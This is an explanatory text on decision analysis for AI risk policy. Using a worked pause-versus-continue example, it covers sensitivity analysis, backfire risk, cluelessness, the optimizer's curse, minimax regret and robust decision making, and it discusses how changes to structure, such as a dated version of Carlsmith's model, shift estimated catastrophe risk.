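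The draft also describes a case in which a careful developer's loss of its lead can lower the total risk, whereas the pause example assumes that this loss is always bad. If enmity is high and the state that is behind has a reasonable chance of winning with inferior technology, it may gamble on that technology. Letting it catch up allows it to compete with a safer version.

Experimental evidence gives the risk-compensation argument less support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' unsafe choices depended on the state of the race, not the level of risk. If companies behave like this, safer technology won't make them bolder, but a pause that leaves one of them behind might. The argument does have theoretical support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms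 race perpetually if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. The experiment provides evidence about how people behave, but it is weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake.

A funder who fears risk compensation can keep funding safety research. A rule that limits performance would stop companies from using the safety gain to increase performance, as the boundary does in the table. The leader could also share knowledge in return for a rival's restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analysed a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one technology and receives other discoveries from the leader.

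### Putting a possible backfire into the model

A modeller who enters a policy as "cuts risk by between 0 and 60%" has assumed that it cannot raise risk. If the direction of the effect is unknown, the range has to include increases in risk. In the pause example, *l* could follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.70. The chance that the pause raises risk is then 6% if the standard deviation is 0.05, and 22% if it is 0.10. The pause remains the better choice in both cases because risk changes linearly with *l*, which keeps the average benefit at 0.88 points.

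The modeller can instead add a chance node for backfire. If a compute limit removes 2 points of risk when it works and adds 3 when it backfires, it is worth having as long as the chance of backfire is below

2 / (2 + 3) = 40%

At 30%, it removes half a point on average. The node takes more work to specify than a bell curve, but it can have parents, such as whether rivals comply. If cheating would make both a pause and a compute limit backfire, the model shows that adopting both doesn't spread the risk.

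Experts should therefore give the chance of backfire and the size of each effect, not just the average. One expert may be sure that a policy removes half a point of risk, while another sees a 70% chance that it removes two points and a 30% chance that it adds three. Both views average to a half-point reduction, so they support the same choice if the decision-maker must act now. But only the second expert's view gives a reason to pay for a study of whether the policy helps or backfires.

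### Cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves questions whether anyone can supply such probabilities for some choices. She notes that even trivial acts have vast unforeseeable consequences. Helping someone across a road may delay other people, and so change whom they meet and which children are born. But we have no more reason to expect these consequences to be good than bad, so they cancel out on average. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In **complex cluelessness**, we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions, and no clear way to weigh them. Saving lives in poor countries, for example, may change population size for generations, for better or worse.

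The dispute over pauses looks like complex cluelessness. One way to represent it is with an unweighted range of probabilities. If *l* could be anything from 0.50 to 0.80, a pause might add 1.4 points of risk or remove 2.0. A decision-maker who recommends a policy only if it is better at every value in the range can't recommend either option.

If we don't know whether a policy would raise or lower risk, we also don't know whether forgoing it would, so this uncertainty doesn't favor leaving things as they are. The 0.8 probability for who will lead if development continues is uncertain too. If it could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, continuing carries a risk of between 10.5% and 14.3%, and its worst case is worse than the pause's, which is 13.2%.

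Defenders of expected value reply that the decision-maker has to choose anyway and should use their best estimate of the average effect, however uncertain. With the example's other numbers fixed, the decision-maker only needs to judge whether *l* averages more than the switching value of 0.62, not estimate it exactly. Greaves's challenge still applies if one sensible person says 0.58, another says 0.68 and no evidence favours either. Each can use expected value to choose, but neither has given the other a reason to change their mind.

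Sometimes the policy can be redesigned so that the disputed number no longer matters. If a pause binds every developer and so leaves the probability of a careful leader unchanged, it lowers the risk by 3 − 1.2*l* points compared with continuing, which is positive for every *l* from 0 to 1. People who have no idea who will lead could still agree on the pause if they accept the other numbers and trust that the pause will end.

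## Why small changes in a model reverse its recommendation

In the pause example, inputs other than the chance that a careful developer leads can also reverse the recommendation. The estimated risk is 10.88% with a pause and 11.76% with the other option, a difference of 0.88 percentage points. The two options would tie if the true risk under a pause were 8% higher than the model's figure, and nobody knows the risk from AI that precisely.

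If every catastrophe probability is divided by ten, the pause is still the better option, because the change affects both options equally. An 8% error in the risk of just one option is enough to reverse the choice. The recommendation depends on the difference between the two risks, which is usually much smaller than the uncertainty about either one.

If each of the two estimated risks has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the chance that the model ranks the options wrongly depends on how strongly the errors are correlated.

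| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that continuing is really safer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 points | 42% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 points | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.4 points | 2% |

The recommendation is fairly reliable when the errors in the options' risk estimates are almost identical, but barely better than a coin toss when they are unrelated, even though the level of risk is equally uncertain in both cases. A modeller should therefore ask experts how much a policy changes the risk, instead of asking different experts about each option and subtracting their answers. A simulation should use the same random draws for every option, because fresh draws would add noise unrelated to the policy.

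### Which inputs can change the choice

Errors about the effects of the pause itself matter most. In the table, the probability of adequate research under a pause varies between 0.65 and 0.75, and the probability that a careful developer leads varies between 0.6 and 0.8. Each entry shows how many percentage points of risk the pause removes, so a negative entry means that the pause adds risk.

| Careful developer leads | Research 0.65 | Research 0.70 | Research 0.75 |
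|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| 0.8 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +3.1 |

Nobody has measured these quantities, and varying them over modest ranges moves the result from 1.4 points of harm to 3.1 points of benefit. A table like this is a **two-way sensitivity analysis**. A one-way analysis changes a single input and holds the rest fixed, and its most useful result is each input's switching value.

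| Input | Value used | Value at which the options tie |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate research, if pause | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Adequate research, if continue | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Careful leader, if pause | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Careful leader, if continue | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Catastrophe, with inadequate research and a careful leader | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Catastrophe, with adequate research and a careless leader | 0.10 | 0.20 |
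| Catastrophe, with adequate research and a careful leader | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Catastrophe, with inadequate research and a careless leader | 0.40 | None |

People are most likely to argue about the last row, since it is the chance of disaster when everything has gone wrong. No value of it can change the choice, which is why learning it was worth nothing in the earlier discussion of information. But a sensitivity analysis of the *total* risk would rank it among the most important inputs, because moving it from 0 to 0.8 roughly doubles the risk with a pause and raises the risk without one by about three-quarters. Jackson and colleagues suggest that an input's inaccuracy may matter less if large changes in the input barely affect the final risk. For choosing a policy, the modeller should test how much those changes affect the difference in risk between options.

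One-way analysis can also make a recommendation look more robust than it is. Pausing remains the safer choice if only research under a pause is lowered, from 0.70 to 0.67, or if only leadership is lowered, from 0.70 to 0.65. Making both changes raises the risk under a pause to 12.1%, and continuing becomes safer.

Varying one figure at a time can also make a recommendation look too fragile. The two options tie if the figure for safety research under continued development rises to 0.64, only 0.04 above the value used. But someone who is too optimistic about safety research is probably too optimistic under both options. Lowering both research figures by 0.05 leaves the pause ahead by 0.82 points, almost the same lead as before.

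### Changes in structure

These changes all keep the same nodes and arrows, but an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum tested how far changing the structure alone could move a result. It kept the steps of Carlsmith's argument but added dates, so that events could happen in different orders. AI could cause a catastrophe, researchers could solve alignment first, or another disaster, such as a nuclear war, could come before either. The analysis drew the dates from a survey of people concerned about AI risk and simulated the sequence of events thousands of times. It fixed the probability of each step at its average so that only the new structure could change the result.

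The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. About a fifth of the respondents expected alignment before catastrophe, and the simulation includes their answers. In a model that used only the median dates, alignment would always arrive too late, because the median for alignment was 2060, a few years after the median for catastrophe. Part of the reduction is not an improvement, because some of the risk moved to other disasters that happened before an AI catastrophe could.

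This modelling choice produced a fall of almost a third, which is as large as the effect of a strong policy. The new structure also changes how much effect a policy has in the model. Carlsmith's chain has no dates, so delaying advanced AI has no effect unless the modeller lowers one of the probabilities by hand. In the dated version, moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk.

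That benefit also depends on the assumption that alignment needs time. If it mainly needs money or expertise, a delay alone may do little, as the forum analysis acknowledges. The analysis also assumes that researchers solve alignment in a single step. Its author claimed only to have shown that people argue a lot about the numbers and hardly at all about the structure, not to have built a better model than Carlsmith's for every purpose.

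Omitting an arrow from the diagram can also reverse a ranking. In the pause example, adequate research (*S*) and a careful leader (*L*) are independent once the decision is fixed. They might instead occur together as often as their probabilities allow, perhaps because careful leaders pay for most safety research.

- Under a pause, both hold 70% of the time and neither holds otherwise. The risk is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 13.4%.
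- Under continued development, both hold 60% of the time, a careful developer leads without adequate research 20% of the time, and neither holds 20% of the time. The risk is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 13.2%.

Continuing is now slightly safer, although none of the eight probabilities has changed. This reversal requires very strong dependence (about four-fifths of the maximum), so the objection probably doesn't undermine the pause example. Dependence could arise in many more places in a larger model. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form 45. They take this as a reason to keep models small, because modelling the dependence may require extra numbers that are too uncertain to make it worthwhile.

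The recommendation also depends on the argument's logical form, as it did on the AND/OR gates in ASI-PATH. Suppose every step starts at 50%, and a funder can improve either one step by 40 percentage points or three steps by 15 points each.

| Form of the argument | Risk removed by improving one step | Risk removed by improving all three |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe requires three failures | 10.0 points | 8.2 points |
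| Survival requires three successes | 10.0 points | 15.0 points |

Both forms of the model have three uncertain conditions with even odds, but the funder should concentrate on one step in the first form and spread the money in the second. People could therefore agree on every number and still recommend opposite programmes because they disagree about which form is right.

A model's recommendation also depends on which options it includes. The pause was the better of two options. Suppose we add a third, in which development continues but a government pays for enough safety research to raise *S* from 0.60 to 0.65, half the gain from a pause, with no effect on who leads. The risk is then 10.74%, slightly lower than with the pause, so the recommendation changes to the third option.

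### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Adding options creates a different problem, which decision analysts call the **optimizer's curse**. Suppose a government compares ten policies, each of which would remove one percentage point of risk. Its estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The policy that looks best will appear to remove about 2.5 points on average, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select the policy with the largest overestimate.

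The usual correction moves each estimate towards the average for policies of its kind, and moves the least reliable estimates furthest:

corrected effect = average + [*V* / (*V* + *E*)] × (estimate − average)

Adjusting a policy's estimated effect for error moves it toward the average effect of similar policies. The adjusted estimate keeps a fraction *V*/(*V* + *E*) of its original distance from that average, where *V* is the variance of the true effects among those policies and *E* is the variance of the estimate's error. Suppose true effects average one point, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A crude estimate of 2.5 points, with a standard error of one point, shrinks to 1.3. A well-studied policy with an estimate of 1.8 points and a standard error of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.64, so the adjustment makes it the better choice.

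If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the correction lowers the estimated benefits without changing their order. That can still matter when a policy is expensive. The order can change when some estimates rest on weaker evidence than others, as in AI policy, where the evidence for a worldwide pause is far weaker than the evidence for a new inspection tool. But the correction requires an average and a spread for the benefits of AI policies, and these are guesses too. Someone sceptical of all AI policies would choose a low average, and the corrected estimates would then reflect much of that scepticism.

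### Using several models

A modeller who can't decide between two structures can build both. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop largely agreed that the field should expect many models and that this is an advantage. When models disagree, comparing their assumptions helps locate the one that matters. It is also useful to find that models agree on which of three interventions is best, even when their estimates of the damage are far apart.

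Agreement between models is much weaker evidence for a policy if the models share a source. The 2023 Analytica model and AMTAIR's main example both start from Carlsmith's six premises, so a policy that does well in both has passed nearly the same test twice. A better test would compare a model built on a chain of premises with one that depends on which event happens first, or with one in which several companies respond to one another.

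Averaging across models is also difficult. Jackson and colleagues cite weather forecasting, where researchers weight each model by the accuracy of its past predictions. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so the weights would have to come from judgement. In the pause example, weighting the independent and strongly dependent versions equally gives the pause an average advantage of about 0.3 points. Reporting only that average would hide the disagreement between the two versions.

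### Choosing without a single set of probabilities

Some methods try to avoid choosing one probability for each input. **Imprecise probabilities**, the unweighted ranges used earlier for cluelessness, often produce no recommendation, but they can eliminate options. For example, continuing development with extra research funding is safer than continuing without it, whatever the chance that a careful developer leads. The decision-maker can therefore drop unfunded development and compare only funded development with the pause.

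**Minimax regret** always recommends an action. *Lecture 04* (2025), a set of course slides, defines an action's regret in a given state of the world as the value of the best action in that state minus its own value. The rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies the rule to the two extreme corners of the earlier range, where a pause carries a 13.18% risk if it goes badly and an 8.70% risk if it goes well.

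| Option | Regret if a pause would go badly | Regret if a pause would go well | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1.02 points | 3.06 points | 3.06 points |
| Continue with research funding | 0 | 2.04 points | 2.04 points |
| Pause | 2.44 points | 0 | 2.44 points |

The rule selects research funding. It is attractive because the analyst doesn't have to estimate how likely each case is, but its result depends heavily on which cases and options the analyst lists.

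Without the funding option, the largest regret is 1.42 points for the pause and 3.06 for continuing, so the rule selects the pause. Suppose an option is added that carries an 8% risk if a pause would go badly and a 15% risk if it would go well. The largest regrets become 5.18 points for the pause, 3.76 for continuing and 6.30 for the new option, so adding an option that the rule does not select changes its choice from the pause to continuing.

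Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed **robust decision making** (RDM), a broader procedure for planning under deep uncertainty. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with analysis that starts from a best estimate of the future. According to Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, the computing is meant to stress-test strategies over many plausible futures and find the conditions that matter for policy, rather than to improve predictions.

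In the pause example, an analyst would start by looking for the cases where the pause fails. Across all combinations of research between 0.65 and 0.75 and leadership between 0.6 and 0.8, the pause is worse than continuing in about 18%. In all of these cases, a careful developer leads less than 72% of the time, and in most of them the research gain is also small. This suggests changing the pause, for example by adding inspections strict enough to keep leadership above 0.7. The pause then fails in fewer than 1% of the remaining combinations.

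The 18% is a share of the combinations tried, and it is a probability only if someone thinks all the combinations are equally likely. The search also cannot find failures outside the model, so it would miss the reversal from strong dependence between research and leadership unless the analyst included a version with that dependence. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, based on a 2022 talk for policy researchers, recommends varying the model's structure as well as its parameters for this kind of reason. It also recommends looking for policies that do well on several objectives at once.

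In AI policy, recommendations to plan for deep uncertainty are easier to find than worked results. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's guidance on robust decision making (RDM) and an application of it to British state support for nuclear power. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also assumes deep uncertainty, and argues that regulators need the capacity to act early, rules that respond quickly to changing conditions, and risk thresholds suited to complex systems. These aims are sensible, but they don't show whether a pause is better than a compute limit.

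*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* describes the growth of AI scenario modelling as welcome, but most of it as strategic and much more illustrative than comprehensive. A few vivid scenarios can't replace RDM, which depends on testing enough cases to find where a policy fails.

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) puts more weight on the people involved and wants experts, decision-makers and the public to work out robust policies together. That could help with AI, since an option that one group misses may be obvious to another. It wouldn't settle disputes about values, and a policy that everyone finds tolerable may still be far from the safest.

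### How good a model has to be

The standard a model must meet depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues distinguish between using a model to check whether a system has crossed a risk threshold and using one to compare safeguards. Checking a threshold requires cautious, upper-bound estimates. Comparing safeguards requires an accurate account of how each one reduces the risk, but rough or even low estimates of the total risk may be enough. They warn that using one model for both jobs could distort the answers.

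Risk estimates that are too low because they omit some risks are safe for comparing policies only if the policies would affect the omitted risks equally. Suppose a model covers half of the total risk, and policy A removes 30% of that half while policy B removes 20%. A ranks higher in the model. But if A does nothing about the other half and B removes 20% of it too, A cuts total risk by 15% and B cuts it by 20%, so B is the better policy.

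Workshop participants doubted that complex models were worth building with such poor data, since added detail can make a result look more accurate than it is while making it more sensitive to weak assumptions. Jackson and colleagues list influence diagrams among the possible designs, but found no consensus on which design suits which kind of AI risk.

Touzet and colleagues are more enthusiastic about quantification, which they argue makes it easier to compare scenarios, weigh risks against benefits, and see at which step a safeguard would help most. They also warn against quantitative bias, the tendency to give a number extra weight because it looks precise. They describe the graph in a Bayesian network as a strong assumption that is hard to validate.

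One recommendation for high-stakes decisions is to present a family of risk curves that shows both the probability of each level of harm and how confident the analysts are in it. This describes a risk well but can mislead someone choosing between policies. The curves for two policies could overlap almost completely even if one policy were safer under every set of assumptions, so decision-makers also need a curve for the difference between the policies.

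Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they reviewed combine probabilities with fixed requirements. An aircraft must be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept probabilistic assessments as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them. Fixed requirements like these don't depend on a difference of 0.88 points between two uncertain risks.

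They want similar guarantees for the most severe AI risks, but concede that developers can't yet provide them. Engineers can list the serious accidents a reactor must withstand, but nobody has a complete list for a general-purpose AI, which may also find ways around a rule. For now, fixed requirements can cover what inspectors can check, such as whether a training run has stopped, but somebody still has to judge whether stopping it makes a catastrophe less likely.

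### The same fragility without a model

A minister who supports a pause because it "buys time" is also making a fragile judgement. As in the pause example, they must think that the extra research outweighs any loss of the careful developer's lead. If the true figure for leadership after a pause is 0.60 rather than 0.70, the minister is as wrong as the model, but nobody can look up the minister's figure or work out that the argument fails at 0.62. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that building a model exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence before anyone adds numbers.

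This defence doesn't show that models lead to better decisions. An experienced official may allow for things the diagram leaves out, such as how a rival government behaved in earlier negotiations, and may be less certain than a figure of 10.88% suggests. An advocate can also adjust a model's inputs after seeing the results, and within the ranges above can make the pause look 3.1 points safer or 1.4 points more dangerous. Agreeing on the ranges before anyone runs the model would limit this, and letting an opponent of the policy propose half of them would limit it further.
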